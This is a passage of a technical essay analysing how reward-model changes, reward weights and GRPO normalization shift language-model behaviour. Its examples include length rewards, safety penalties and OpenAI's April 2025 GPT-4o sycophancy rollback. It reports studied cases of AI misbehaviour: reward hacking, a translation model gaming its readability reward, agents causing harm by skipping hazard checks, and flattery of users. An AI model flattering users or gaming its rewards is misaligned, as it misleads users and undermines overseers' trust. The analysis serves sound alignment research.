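Model-1 was the baseline. Xu trained Model-2 on the same prompts in the same proportions but slightly modified its safety reward model. Model-3 had the same reward models as Model-1, but its training left out about 200 prompts that human annotators had struggled to classify as unsafe or normal.

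Xu compared the models on safety and human-values benchmarks that differed from the training data. The modified reward model led to "significant and widespread performance shifts", and removing the 200 prompts also made a large difference. Xu shows the scores in a chart but doesn't say in the discussion how many points they changed by or whether they rose or fell.

A large effect is plausible in theory. Xu set β to 0.001, which is too small to limit how far behavior can move if rewards range over one point. Xu also sampled eight responses to each prompt and normalized their rewards as a group. Suppose seven responses score 0.90 and the eighth scores 0.91. If the algorithm divides by the group's standard deviation, as GRPO commonly does, it favors the eighth as strongly as if it had scored 1 and the others 0. Lowering the eighth response's score by 0.02 would make the algorithm discourage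 it equally strongly.

Even a large, well-measured shift wouldn't demonstrate the discontinuity in Xu's theorems, because the KL penalty rules out true jumps in the optimal policy.

### How much the experiment establishes

Xu calls the result strong evidence of brittleness. The result suggests brittleness but doesn't measure it, because measuring sensitivity requires knowing how much both the reward and the behavior changed. "Slight" is also ambiguous. In Xu's theorems, the size of a change is the largest difference it makes to any reward. A new safety reward model could match the old one on 99% of responses and give opposite scores on the rest. That change would be small on average but very large by this measure.

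Accuracy wouldn't settle the question either, because two scorers that are each right 86% of the time could disagree on as many as 28% of cases. Xu's work grew out of a project described in *SafeWork-R1* (2025), whose safety scorer was right on 94% of one public test set and 86% of the project's own test set. Xu doesn't say whether the experiment used that scorer.

The comparison also has only one model per condition and no estimate of how much scores vary between seeds. *Correctness vs Efficiency* found a standard deviation between seeds of at most about 0.5 points for its larger coding model. With that much noise, two runs that differed only in seed would be more than 1.4 points apart about one time in 20. With the 4.4-point standard deviation from the Greek reasoning experiments, that threshold would be 12 points. Xu also tried a second training framework and found comparable learning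 curves and final performance. This suggests that the noise was not extreme, but Xu gives no numbers for it.

The result for the 200 prompts is even harder to interpret, because removing prompts changes which ones are grouped together in each update and so can alter a run much as a new seed would. Xu is more cautious about another group's experiments with different mixtures of training data, noting that a change in data may not be a small change in the effective reward, but the same caution applies to removing these prompts.

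In the paper's limitations section, Xu acknowledges that the analysis "currently lacks systematic empirical validation designed to quantitatively test the theory's predictions".

A decisive experiment would use several versions of the safety reward model, starting with one that differs only in its random seed and moving to larger changes. For each version, researchers would report how often the old and new reward models rank the policy's responses differently and how much their scores differ. They would train several policies per version to separate the reward model's effect from seed noise, and publish the score on every benchmark. A control run would remove 200 random safety prompts instead of the ambiguous ones. Repeating the experiment with a larger β would test whether near-ties in reward cause the shifts, which should shrink if they do.

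### Reward models that differ only in their seed

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, studied one of the smallest possible changes to a reward model, a different random seed. They pretrained five T5 language models at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, varying only the seed within each size. For each of three tasks (summarizing Reddit posts, helpful dialogue and factually consistent summarization), they then fine-tuned every model five times with different seeds, which produced 25 reward models of each size per task.

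The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on data like their training data. At the largest size, accuracy averaged 71.4% for Reddit summaries and 69.2% for dialogue, with standard deviations of 0.8 and 0.6 points. But when two reward models with different pretraining seeds each picked the best of 16 responses, they picked different ones more than half the time on both tasks. Some of those picks may have been nearly equal in quality, so behavior may have differed less often than the picks did.

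As Eisenstein and colleagues trained a summarization policy with reinforcement learning, the reward models increasingly disagreed on how to rank its responses, especially when β was low. Two reward models that look interchangeable before training may therefore disagree about the trained policy's responses. Reward models with different pretraining seeds also disagreed more than those with the same seed. Eisenstein and colleagues point out that the two reward models in Bai and colleagues' split-data test shared their pretraining, so that test may have understated reward hacking.

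Reward models can disagree even when they share nearly all their parameters. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) attached ten reward heads, the final layers that produce the score, to one frozen 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. The heads had about 2,000 parameters each and were trained on the same data, but they differed substantially in how far they scored preferred responses above rejected ones.

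Replacing one general-purpose model with another as the scorer can be a larger change. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) used an 8-billion-parameter Llama model as its reward model, with a one-sentence description of what the user wanted to hear. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the same kind of responses in the same role, the two models' rankings had a Kendall's τ of 0.438, where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation. Ignoring ties, they put about 28% of pairs in opposite orders. Agreement between Claude and another model was much higher, at 0.745, on a more concretely defined evaluation score. Replacing the scorer may therefore be riskier when the scoring instructions are vague.

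### Which differences in score change behavior

The covariance formula can estimate the effect of replacing a reward model. Let $\delta(y)=r_{\text{new}}(y)-r_{\text{old}}(y)$ be the difference between the two reward models' scores for response $y$. Replacing the old reward model is equivalent to keeping it and adding δ as another signal with the same weight $w_i$. If $w_i\delta$ is small compared with β, the rate $G$ of a behavior changes by about

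$$\Delta G\approx\frac{w_i}{\beta}\,\mathrm{Cov}_{y\sim\pi^*}\big(g(y),\,\delta(y)\big)$$

where $g(y)$ is 1 if the response shows the behavior and 0 otherwise. Differences in score that are unrelated to refusal, for example, have almost no effect on the refusal rate, even if they reverse many rankings. A small difference that consistently favors refusals does raise it.

Suppose a model refuses a borderline request 20% of the time, and a new reward model with a weight of 1 scores every refusal 0.05 higher than the old one did. The exact solution then gives a refusal rate of 29% at β = 0.1 and 97% at β = 0.01.

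*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz et al., 2026) proves a general limit on how much the outcome can differ between two reward models. The limit is proportional to the typical (root-mean-square) difference between their scores on the reference model's responses, multiplied by a factor that can be as large as $e^{2M/\beta}/\beta$, where $M$ is the largest absolute score that either reward model gives. For scores between −1 and 1, this factor is at most 7.4 at β = 1 but can reach about 4.9 billion at β = 0.1.

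Similar scores on the reference model's responses therefore suggest similar policies only when β is large relative to the rewards. When β is small, the policy can favor responses that were too rare in the reference model to affect the average difference. The limit describes optimal policies, but in Monteiro Paes and colleagues' experiments, policies trained with GRPO and other standard algorithms fell well short of the best possible reward for their divergence.

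### Why equal accuracy can give different results

Accuracy depends only on how a reward model ranks responses, but training also depends on how far apart their scores are. Suppose one reward model scores three responses 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, and another scores them 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49. Both rank the responses in the same order, but at β = 0.1, training on the first multiplies the odds of the best response over the worst by about 3,000, while training on the second multiplies them by only 1.2.

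*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that training is slow when a reward model gives similar scores to the responses the policy is likely to write. The minimum time needed to raise average reward by a given amount grows as the inverse cube root of the variance of these scores, so cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes that minimum ten times longer.

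The experiment used a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, with a strong public reward model standing in for true human preferences. Five of the reward models tested were trained on different mixtures of preference data. A sixth ranked every pair of responses correctly but gave the two responses in each pair similar scores. All the reward models were put on the same overall scale, and each was used to train three policies.

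| Reward model | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|
| Five trained reward models | 59–66% | 0.31–0.63 |
| Perfect ranking, similar scores | 100% | 0.11 |

The perfectly accurate reward model raised the true reward significantly more slowly than the less accurate ones. Across the reward models, the gain in true reward after one epoch (one pass through the prompts) correlated at 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's responses. These correlations come from only a handful of reward models, one of which Razin and colleagues built to be accurate but slow. Accuracy mattered more later in training. Policies trained with imperfect reward models stopped improving sooner and could get worse through reward hacking. Which of two reward models does better can therefore depend on how long training lasts.

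The best reward model also depends on the policy. Razin and colleagues trained several language models with four public reward models, and no single reward model led to the highest true reward for all of them. A safety reward model that worked well for one release might give nearly equal scores to the responses the next release tends to write.

In a weighted mixture, replacing a reward model can also change its effective weight. If a new safety reward model ranks responses as the old one did but with score differences half as large, the effect is the same as halving the safety weight. Group normalization cancels this rescaling when each prompt has only one reward model, as in Xu's experiment, but not when the algorithm adds several rewards before normalizing.

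### When averaging lowers sensitivity

A developer can rely less on any one reward model by averaging the scores of several, which together are called an ensemble. Suppose five reward models score refusals of the borderline request with errors of +0.05, +0.02, 0, −0.03 and −0.04. The errors average to zero, so a policy trained on the average score refuses 20% of the time, as it would with perfect scores. The developer then replaces the reward model whose error is +0.05 with one whose error is −0.05.

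| Training reward | Refusals at β = 0.1, before → after | Refusals at β = 0.01, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| The replaced reward model alone | 29% → 13% | 97% → 0.2% |
| Average of five | 20% → 17% | 20% → 3% |

When the score is the average of five reward models, replacing one of them changes the score a fifth as much as it would if that model were used alone. At β = 0.01, even this smaller change has a large effect on refusals.

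Retraining the whole ensemble is a bigger change. If the reward models' errors are independent, the error in their average shrinks with the square root of their number, so the average of five models has about 45% of the error of one. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that, as the ensemble grows, the true reward of the optimal policy converges at this rate to the true reward from training on the average of all the reward models that the same process could produce. If that average is biased, a larger ensemble makes the outcome more consistent without removing the bias.

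Eisenstein and colleagues tested ensembles of five reward models on Reddit summaries. Each ensemble picked the best of several summaries, and a larger reward model judged whether the pick was better than a summary from the starting model. At the largest size, summaries picked by single reward models won 85.3% of these comparisons on average. The win rate was 87.3% for ensembles that differed only in their fine-tuning seeds and 90% for ensembles with different pretraining seeds. In reinforcement learning, ensembles with different pretraining seeds also gave a better trade-off between reward and divergence, and they were the least prone to reward hacking.

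These results show that ensembles improve quality, but they are only indirect evidence about sensitivity. A direct test would be to train several policies, each against an independently built ensemble, and measure how much the policies' behavior differs.

Some errors survived averaging because the reward models shared them. In the dialogue preference data, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses were lists. After reinforcement learning, the share rose to roughly 50% with three of the five reward models and with the ensemble. If the reference model also wrote lists 8% of the time, a reward advantage for lists of only 2.4 times β would bring the optimal policy to 50%. Training for summary quality doubled the length of the summaries and the amount of text they copied from the source. Training for factual consistency made summaries shorter, with fewer numbers.

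Eisenstein and colleagues also tried subtracting the standard deviation of the five scores from their average, which penalizes responses that the reward models disagree about. This made little difference overall, and it can't correct an error that all five models share. The researchers suggest that reward models extrapolate in the same wrong way on responses far from their training data, and reinforcement learning can push a policy toward those responses.

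Running several reward models also takes more computing power. *Reward Model Routing in Alignment* (2025) describes an existing method, LASER, that uses less by choosing one reward model from a pool for each batch of prompts, based on results so far. Each update then depends on a single reward model, so independent errors can cancel only over many batches, and only if LASER keeps switching between reward models.

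Correcting errors that the reward models share requires changing the models themselves. In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) split a reward model's internal representation of a response into two parts and use only one to compute the score. Training moves features such as length and flattering phrasing into the other part, and the developer doesn't have to name those features in advance. They report that the resulting reward models are less sensitive to length and flattery and lead to better policies. Adopting such a reward model for an already trained assistant would itself change the reward, and could shift other behavior if β is small.

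## Length rewards whose weights do little or a great deal

Reasoning models can write thousands of tokens before they answer, which uses computing power and keeps users waiting. Developers therefore often combine a reward for correct answers with a reward for short ones. Because length is easy to measure exactly, experiments with these rewards show unusually clearly how behavior responds to a reward weight. In one experiment, halving the weight made almost no difference, while in another, a coefficient of 0.0003 was enough to control length closely.

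### A weight that hardly matters

In the NVIDIA study *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained DeepSeek-R1-7B on 40,000 competition-level mathematics problems. A response earned 1 for a correct answer and 1 for staying within 4,000 tokens. The researchers kept the correctness weight at 1 and trained separate models with length weights of 1.0, 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25, using both GRPO and their own variant, GDPO. They then sampled 16 responses to each test problem. Before training, 85.6% of the model's responses to 2024 AIME problems exceeded the limit, and 55.4% were correct.

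| Length weight | Overlong, GRPO | Overlong, GDPO | Correct, GRPO | Correct, GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 2.1% | 0.2% | 50.2% | 53.1% |
| 0.75 | 2.5% | 1.5% | 51.2% | 54.4% |
| 0.5 | 2.3% | 0.8% | 52.1% | 53.8% |
| 0.25 | 4.9% | 3.9% | 53.3% | 54.7% |

Cutting the length reward's weight from 1.0 to 0.75 changed the overlong rate by 0.4 percentage points under GRPO and 1.3 points under GDPO. Cutting it to 0.5 changed the rate by 0.2 and 0.6 points, respectively. Under both algorithms, the rate was lower at 0.5 than at 0.75, although a weaker length reward should raise it. The rate rose clearly only at 0.25. On MATH, an easier test set, the rate under GRPO stayed between 0.3% and 0.6% at all four weights.

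Each rate comes from 480 responses to the 30 AIME problems, so 0.4 points is about two responses. Liu and colleagues report no repeated runs for this sweep. Seed noise could therefore explain part of the increase at 0.25, where 12 to 15 more responses were overlong than at 0.5. It is much less likely to explain the overall pattern, since the rate fell from 85.6% to below 5% for all eight models.

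### How GRPO normalizes rewards

GRPO samples a group of responses to the same prompt and adds up the weighted rewards of each one. It then subtracts the group's average total and divides by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_j=\frac{R_j-\bar R}{\sigma_R}$$

Here $R_j$ is the total reward of response $j$, and $A_j$ is its advantage. Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely, in proportion to the size of the advantage.

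Suppose a group has two responses, and the first is both wrong and too long, so its total reward is 0. If the second achieves one of the two goals, its total is 1. The average is 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.7071, so the advantages are −0.7071 and +0.7071. If the second response achieves both goals, its total is 2, the average is 1 and the standard deviation is 1.4142. The advantages are again −0.7071 and +0.7071, so the model learns no more from a response that achieves both goals than from one that achieves only one. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) notes that in a group of two, dividing by the standard deviation keeps only the sign of the difference in reward.

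Weights can lose their effect in the same way. If one response is correct but too long and the other is short but wrong, the correct one gets an advantage of +0.7071 whether the length weight is 0.99 or 0.25. At 1.0 the two tie, and both get an advantage of zero. Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) prove in *BalCapRL* that, in a group of any size, GRPO gives responses with the same weighted total the same advantage, regardless of which rewards make up that total.

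Because GDPO normalizes the rewards separately before weighting and adding them, the second response in the first example gets +0.7071 if it achieves one goal and +1.4142 if it achieves both. GDPO then normalizes these sums across the whole batch of prompts.

### When a weight cancels out

Now suppose every response in a group is correct, so only the length reward $\ell_j$ varies. With a length weight of $w$, each total is $1+w\ell_j$, and the advantage is

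$$A_j=\frac{(1+w\ell_j)-(1+w\bar\ell)}{w\,\sigma_\ell}=\frac{\ell_j-\bar\ell}{\sigma_\ell}$$

GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from each response's reward, then divides by the group's standard deviation. When the responses to a prompt are all correct or all wrong, only the length reward varies, so its weight cancels out. On such prompts, GRPO pushes the model toward short responses as hard at a weight of 0.25 as at 1.0. A weight of 0.001 would have the same effect. Only a weight of zero, or one small enough to be comparable to the small constant that most code adds to the standard deviation, would remove this pressure.

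*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) derives this cancellation for groups in which every attempt fails, and shows that it can make training collapse. Wang trained agents on simulated household tasks, with a reward of 10 for completing a task and a small reward for predicting what they would observe next. With the coefficient on the prediction reward at 0.01, 0.03 or 0.1, the advantages in failed groups were about equally large, and all three runs collapsed to a success rate of 1% or less because the agents settled into situations that were easy to predict. The success rate was 49.5% without the prediction reward, and 51.6% when Wang kept that reward but stopped dividing by the standard deviation.

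Removing the division doesn't always help. Liu and colleagues tried it on a 1.5-billion-parameter model learning to call software tools, with five runs per method. The model used the required output format 76% of the time under standard GRPO and 0% of the time without the division.

Cancellation can explain only part of the length result. GDPO applies the weights after normalizing within the group, so they don't cancel, yet its overlong rate also changed little between length weights of 1.0 and 0.5. Under either algorithm, the length weight affects the advantages in groups where both rewards vary. Suppose 8 of 16 responses are correct, and the only one over the length limit is correct. Its advantage depends on the length weight as follows.

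| Length weight | Advantage under GRPO | Advantage under GDPO, before batch normalization |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | −0.85 | −2.78 |
| 0.75 | −0.40 | −1.84 |
| 0.5 | +0.06 | −0.91 |
| 0.25 | +0.53 | +0.03 |

GDPO penalizes the overlong response more heavily because it is the only one. When 15 of 16 responses are within the limit, the length reward has a standard deviation of 0.25, so the overlong response gets a normalized length score of −3.75. The length reward's weight has to fall to about 0.26 before GDPO stops discouraging this correct response. This is consistent with GDPO's lower overlong rates at every weight and their clear rise at 0.25.

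### The easier reward comes first

Liu and colleagues attribute the insensitivity to the difference in difficulty between the two rewards. Writing less is much easier than solving a competition problem, and they argue that a model tends to maximize the easier reward first, whatever the weights. Their training curves for a 1.5-billion-parameter model fit this explanation. Under both algorithms, the length reward was almost at its maximum within about 100 steps, while correctness fell and then had to recover. Once nearly all responses are within the limit, most responses in a group receive the same length reward, so it provides little training signal at any weight.

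*Multi-Reward Hacking* proves a version of this claim for rewards with equal weights. In its simplified model, one behavior always earns an easy reward, while another pursues a harder reward and sometimes fails. The average course of GRPO training ends in the easy behavior even if the model initially prefers the other. In the paper's language model experiments, lowering the weight on the easy reward delayed the loss of correctness but didn't prevent it, and a weight that was safe for one model size failed for another.

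Comparing average rewards suggests why the weight has to fall so far. Suppose a model solves a problem with probability $p_s$ when it answers briefly and $p_l$ when it exceeds the limit. With a length reward of weight $w$, a short response earns $p_s+w$ on average and a long one earns $p_l$. The long response therefore earns more only if it raises the chance of success by more than $w$, which is 50 percentage points at a weight of 0.5 and 25 at 0.25. Few AIME problems seem to offer gains that large, since accuracy fell by only about 5 points when GRPO training at a weight of 1.0 eliminated nearly all the long responses.

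### Paying for length only when the answer is correct

A conditional reward gives credit for one quality only if the response also has another, more important one. Liu and colleagues repeated the sweep with a length reward that only correct responses could receive.

| Length weight | Overlong, GRPO | Overlong, GDPO | Correct, GRPO | Correct, GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 29.2% | 12.3% | 53.3% | 57.7% |
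| 0.75 | 38.3% | 31.9% | 55.5% | 56.0% |
| 0.5 | 43.8% | 32.1% | 56.5% | 57.7% |
| 0.25 | 51.2% | 32.8% | 56.8% | 57.7% |

Lowering the weight now makes overlong responses more common. Under GRPO, each cut raises their share on AIME by 5 to 9 points. Under GDPO, the first cut adds 19.6 points and the next two add only 0.9 combined, although the paper describes the increase as steady for both algorithms. On MATH, GDPO's rate rises with each cut, from 1.4% to 5.1%. A developer who used GDPO and tried only weights between 0.25 and 0.75 would conclude from the AIME results that the weight hardly matters.

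The condition helps because it changes the average reward for a short response to $(1+w)p_s$, so a long response is worthwhile if it multiplies the chance of success by more than $1+w$. For example, the model might solve a problem 30% of the time with a short response and 50% with a long one. Under the unconditional reward, this gain of 20 points is too small to justify a long response at any of the four weights. Under the conditional reward, success is 1.67 times as likely with a long response, so a long response is worthwhile at weights of 0.25 and 0.5 but not at 0.75 or 1.0. Different problems cross over at different weights, so the overall rate can change gradually.

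Rewarding brevity only in correct responses also protects correctness. In an experiment with the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, when brevity was rewarded regardless of correctness, the model had a 22% chance of solving a problem at least once in four attempts. Rewarding it only in correct responses raised this to 58%, and responses were still 44% shorter than after training for correctness alone.

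Conditional rewards can still be set badly. *ExpThink* (2026) varied the fraction of the full reward that a 1.5-billion-parameter model earned for a correct but overlong response. At 0.5, the model solved 28.8% of AIME problems. At 0, a correct but overlong response earned no more than a wrong one, and the model learned to write very short, mostly wrong answers, solving only 7.9%. Raising the fraction from 0.5 to 0.7 lengthened responses by over 50%. The weights in the conditional sweep by Liu and colleagues correspond to fractions from 0.5 to 0.8, so their sweep did not test values near 0, where accuracy collapsed.

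### A coefficient of 0.0003

Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to write responses of a length stated in the prompt. The reward was

$$r=\mathbf{1}[\text{correct}]-0.0003\,\big|n_{\text{target}}-n\big|$$

where the first term is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and $n$ is the number of tokens in the response. The coefficient looks negligible next to the reward of 1, but it multiplies a number in the hundreds or thousands. A response 1,000 tokens off target loses 0.3, and one 3,400 tokens off loses slightly more than a correct answer earns. The training targets ranged from 100 to 4,000 tokens, so errors of this size were possible.

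The trained model's average output length was within about 3% of the target on mathematics problems, and within 20–40% on tests unlike its training data. Aggarwal and Welleck used a single coefficient, 0.0003, without extensive tuning, so their result shows that this value is large enough to affect length, but not how much behavior would change at 0.0002 or 0.0004.

As with other reward weights, the number itself is a poor guide to its influence, which also depends on how much the scores vary among responses to the same prompt. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, make this precise for GRPO with large groups. If the rewards are uncorrelated, the correlation between one reward and the advantage is

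$$\rho_i=\frac{w_i\sigma_i}{\sqrt{\sum_k w_k^2\sigma_k^2}}$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of reward $i$ within the group. Two rewards with equal weights and standard deviations of 1 and 5 have correlations of 0.20 and 0.98, so training almost ignores the first.

By this formula, a fixed coefficient's influence can also change during training. Suppose half of a group's responses are correct, and the distance from the target length has a standard deviation of 1,500 tokens. At a coefficient of 0.0003, the length penalty's correlation with the advantage has a magnitude of 0.67, close to the 0.74 for correctness. If the standard deviation later shrinks to 300 tokens, the magnitude for the penalty falls to 0.18, and the advantage depends mostly on correctness.

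Ichihara and colleagues saw the effects of unequal variation when they trained models to translate English into Japanese with equally weighted rewards for accuracy and readability. A Llama model trained with GRPO learned to avoid difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped writing in Japanese. One of its English outputs scored 0.99 for readability. Normalizing each reward separately, as GDPO later did, prevented this.

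Raising a weight may not move behavior in the intended direction. In *Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025), responses became far too long when the length reward had a lower weight than accuracy, and also when it had a higher weight. The paper attributes the second result to a mismatch in scale that left the accuracy reward dominant. Other length settings work much as a developer would expect. When *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) lowered a length penalty from 1.0, response length increased smoothly, while task performance improved and then leveled off.

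### Safety penalties under GRPO

Response length is only a proxy for behavior such as refusing dangerous requests. Two experiments varied safety penalties directly, and their results conflict.

In *TAP*, Dong, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained agents on harmless requests that occasionally involved a hidden hazard, so that acting without checking could cause irreversible damage. Checking first always reduced the reward slightly. For an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, GRPO raised the share of hazardous episodes that ended in harm from 91.6% to 99.7%. Multiplying all negative rewards by 4 lowered that share only to 98.6%, and multiplying them by 8 lowered it to 94.3%. With the multiplier of 8, two other models still caused harm in about 95% and 96% of these episodes.

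Normalization explains much of this. A larger penalty also raises the group's standard deviation, so the advantage of a single harmful response approaches a fixed limit, about −2.5 in a group of eight. The penalty has no effect in groups without a harmful response, and training on those groups still reinforces skipping the check. Dong and colleagues found that the agents did not check more often even where the larger penalty reduced harm.

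*TherapyGym* (2026) found much greater sensitivity in therapy chatbots trained with GRPO. With no safety penalty, the rate of safety violations rose from 13% to 43%. A penalty of 0.1 kept violations low while the chatbot's therapy skills improved, but penalties of 0.2 and 1.0 often made training unstable.

The results of the two sweeps may differ partly because *TAP* enlarged an existing penalty, while *TherapyGym* also tested having none. The smallest change between nonzero penalties in either sweep was a doubling, so the effect of adjusting a safety penalty by 10% or 20% remains unmeasured.

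## The GPT-4o update that made ChatGPT flatter its users

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it made the model flatter users too much. The experiments on length and safety rewards mostly varied one weight at a time, but this update combined several changes to training. OpenAI suspects that the combination caused the flattery, though it hasn't published the measurements needed to confirm this.

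### Release and rollback

OpenAI started the rollout on Thursday, April 24, and finished it the next day. It expected the update to be fairly subtle and didn't announce it in advance. According to OpenAI, the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Staff monitored early use for two days, and by Sunday they saw that the model wasn't behaving as intended. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the instructions that ChatGPT receives before a conversation. On Monday, April 28, they began returning users to the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

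Changing the system prompt was the faster but weaker fix. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) notes that system prompts are easy to modify but affect a model's responses less than changes in post-training do.

According to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the incident, about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time. Neither this account nor the longer one of May 2 reports how often ChatGPT flattered users before or after the update, so the size of the change in behavior is unknown.

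The rollback may have restored a model that was already too agreeable. The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), a reprint of a New York Times investigation, dates one of the first signs of trouble to March, when OpenAI's leaders were receiving emails from people who felt ChatGPT understood them better than any human had.

### A suspected interaction

OpenAI first attributed the flattery to too much focus on short-term feedback, then gave a more specific explanation in a longer account. The update combined several candidate improvements, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.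 It thinks the user ratings probably amplified the shift, because users sometimes favor agreeable responses. Memory made flattery worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence of a broad effect.

If this explanation is right, the incident resulted from an interaction between training changes. But OpenAI called the explanation an early assessment and published no reward weights, effect sizes or ablations (training runs that leave out one change at a time).

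Although each change looked beneficial alone, OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, so one change could have increased flattery by itself without anyone noticing. The reward based on user ratings, for instance, might have caused most of the shift.

The changes could still plausibly have a large combined effect, even if each adds the same reward for flattery regardless of the others. Suppose a model flatters the user in 2% of its responses to some type of prompt, and each of three changes triples the odds of flattery. At β = 0.1, each tripling requires a reward difference of only 0.11.

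| Changes applied | Flattery rate |
|---|---|
| None | 2% |
| Any one | 6% |
| Any two | 16% |
| All three | 36% |

Each change alone adds about 4 percentage points, so a developer who added up the separate effects would expect a rate of 13%. The actual rate is 36%, because the flattery rate follows an S-shaped curve as the combined reward increases.

New signals can also dilute the primary reward without anyone lowering its weight. Suppose a developer uses an algorithm that normalizes the total reward, such as GRPO, and adds a ratings signal that varies as much as the primary reward but is uncorrelated with it. By the formula from Ichihara and colleagues, the primary reward's correlation with the advantage falls from 1 to 0.71. OpenAI's accounts don't name the algorithm behind the update, so we can't tell whether this happened.

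### How the update passed review

OpenAI first ran offline evaluations, which test a model on fixed datasets. These covered mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness. The results generally looked good, including those for behavior.

Experienced staff also spent time talking with the model. Some felt its behavior was slightly off, and some worried about the change in its tone and style. None explicitly flagged sycophancy, although OpenAI had been discussing that risk in GPT-4o for a while.

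A failed safety test could block a release, but these tests focused mostly on direct harm by malicious users. They also included high-stakes questions on topics such as suicide and health. OpenAI tested for hallucinations (false statements presented as fact) and deception too, but mainly to track progress. It reports no specific safety results for this update, but the update presumably passed, since OpenAI runs safety checks before testing a model on users.

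Finally, a small number of users tried the model in an A/B test, which gives different versions to different users and compares the results. OpenAI looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. The users seemed to like the new version.

OpenAI weighed these results against the unease of some expert testers and launched the update because of the positive signals from users. It later called this the wrong decision. Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality* summarizes the New York Times investigation, for which reporters interviewed more than 40 current and former employees. According to this summary, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had raised concerns, and the company overruled the team when A/B tests showed that users kept coming back.

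None of OpenAI's release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI had research projects on related problems, such as mirroring and emotional reliance, but that research wasn't yet part of the release process.

The A/B test was a particularly poor check on this update because it counted thumbs-up ratings, which OpenAI had just started rewarding the model for earning. A good result might therefore have shown only that the model had learned to earn those ratings. A measure not used in training, like the second reward model in Bai and colleagues' split-data test, would have been a better check.

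### Why approval can favor agreement

People may prefer a model that agrees with them even when this is bad for them. *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가* (Lee, 2026) describes an experiment with 2,405 participants by Myra Cheng, Dan Jurafsky and colleagues at Stanford. After one conversation with a flattering model, participants were more certain that they were right and less willing to apologize or make peace. They also trusted the model more and were more inclined to use it again. Such a model would therefore do well in an A/B test that measures approval and return visits.

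Shapira and colleagues explain how such preferences enter a reward model. They consider pairs of responses, one agreeing with a user's false belief and the other correcting it. If the standard preference formula fits the raters' choices exactly, the average reward gap between agreeing and correcting equals the average log-odds that raters choose the agreeing response.

If raters choose the agreeing response 60% of the time in every such pair, the reward gap is log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If the reference model agrees with the false belief 10% of the time, the best policy agrees 14% of the time at β = 1. At β = 0.1, the same mild preference among raters raises that to 86%.

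Agreement can win most comparisons with correction and still have a lower average reward. Suppose nine in ten agreeing responses win 60% of their comparisons, and the tenth is so bad that it wins only 1%. Agreement then wins 54% of comparisons overall, but its average reward is about 0.09 lower. Counting thumbs-up ratings alone could therefore give the wrong idea of what a reward model will learn.

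In the experiments by Shapira and colleagues, the gap favored agreement on roughly 30–40% of prompts. It did so slightly more often when the user disputed the model's first answer than when the user tentatively suggested an answer. The rates were similar for all three reward models, even though they ranged from about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters.

They also found that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model was more sycophantic after reinforcement learning from human feedback than before it, although they compared only one pair of models.

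Shapira and colleagues produced the two kinds of response by instructing a model either to support the user's view or to put accuracy first. Some of the reward gap may therefore come from the encouraging tone of the agreeing responses rather than from the agreement itself.

Thumbs-up data may be especially prone to this bias because the person who rates the response also wrote the prompt. If the prompt contains a user's false belief, a response that corrects it contradicts the person rating it. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that training on such ratings makes models more sycophantic than training on ratings from other people, but they didn't test this. Their results make OpenAI's explanation more plausible but can't show how much the ratings reward contributed to the April update's flattery.

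### A penalty that cancels the increase

Shapira and colleagues also derive a correction that stops reinforcement learning from making a model more sycophantic. It subtracts a penalty λ from the reward of any response that agrees with a user's false belief. With β as defined here, the penalty for prompt $x$ is

$$\lambda(x)=\max\left\{0,\;\beta\log\frac{m_1(x)}{m_0(x)}\right\}$$

Here $m_1$ is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the reference model's agreeing responses, and $m_0$ is the same average over its correcting responses. If training would otherwise increase agreement, this penalty brings it back to exactly the reference model's rate. Among policies that agree no more often than the reference model, the resulting policy has the smallest KL divergence from the uncorrected optimum, so it keeps as much as possible of what the model learned from the rest of the reward.

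In the example with the 60% preference, a penalty of 0.41 lowers agreement from 86% back to 10%, and the same penalty would restore 10% at any β. When scores vary among the agreeing responses, the right penalty depends on β. Suppose the reference model agrees 10% of the time and correcting responses score 0. Of the agreeing responses, 90% score −0.1 and the other 10% score +0.3. No penalty is needed at β = 1, but the right penalty is 0.085 at β = 0.1 and 0.185 at β = 0.05. A developer who halved β from 0.1 to 0.05 but kept the penalty at 0.085 would get a model that agrees 45% of the time.

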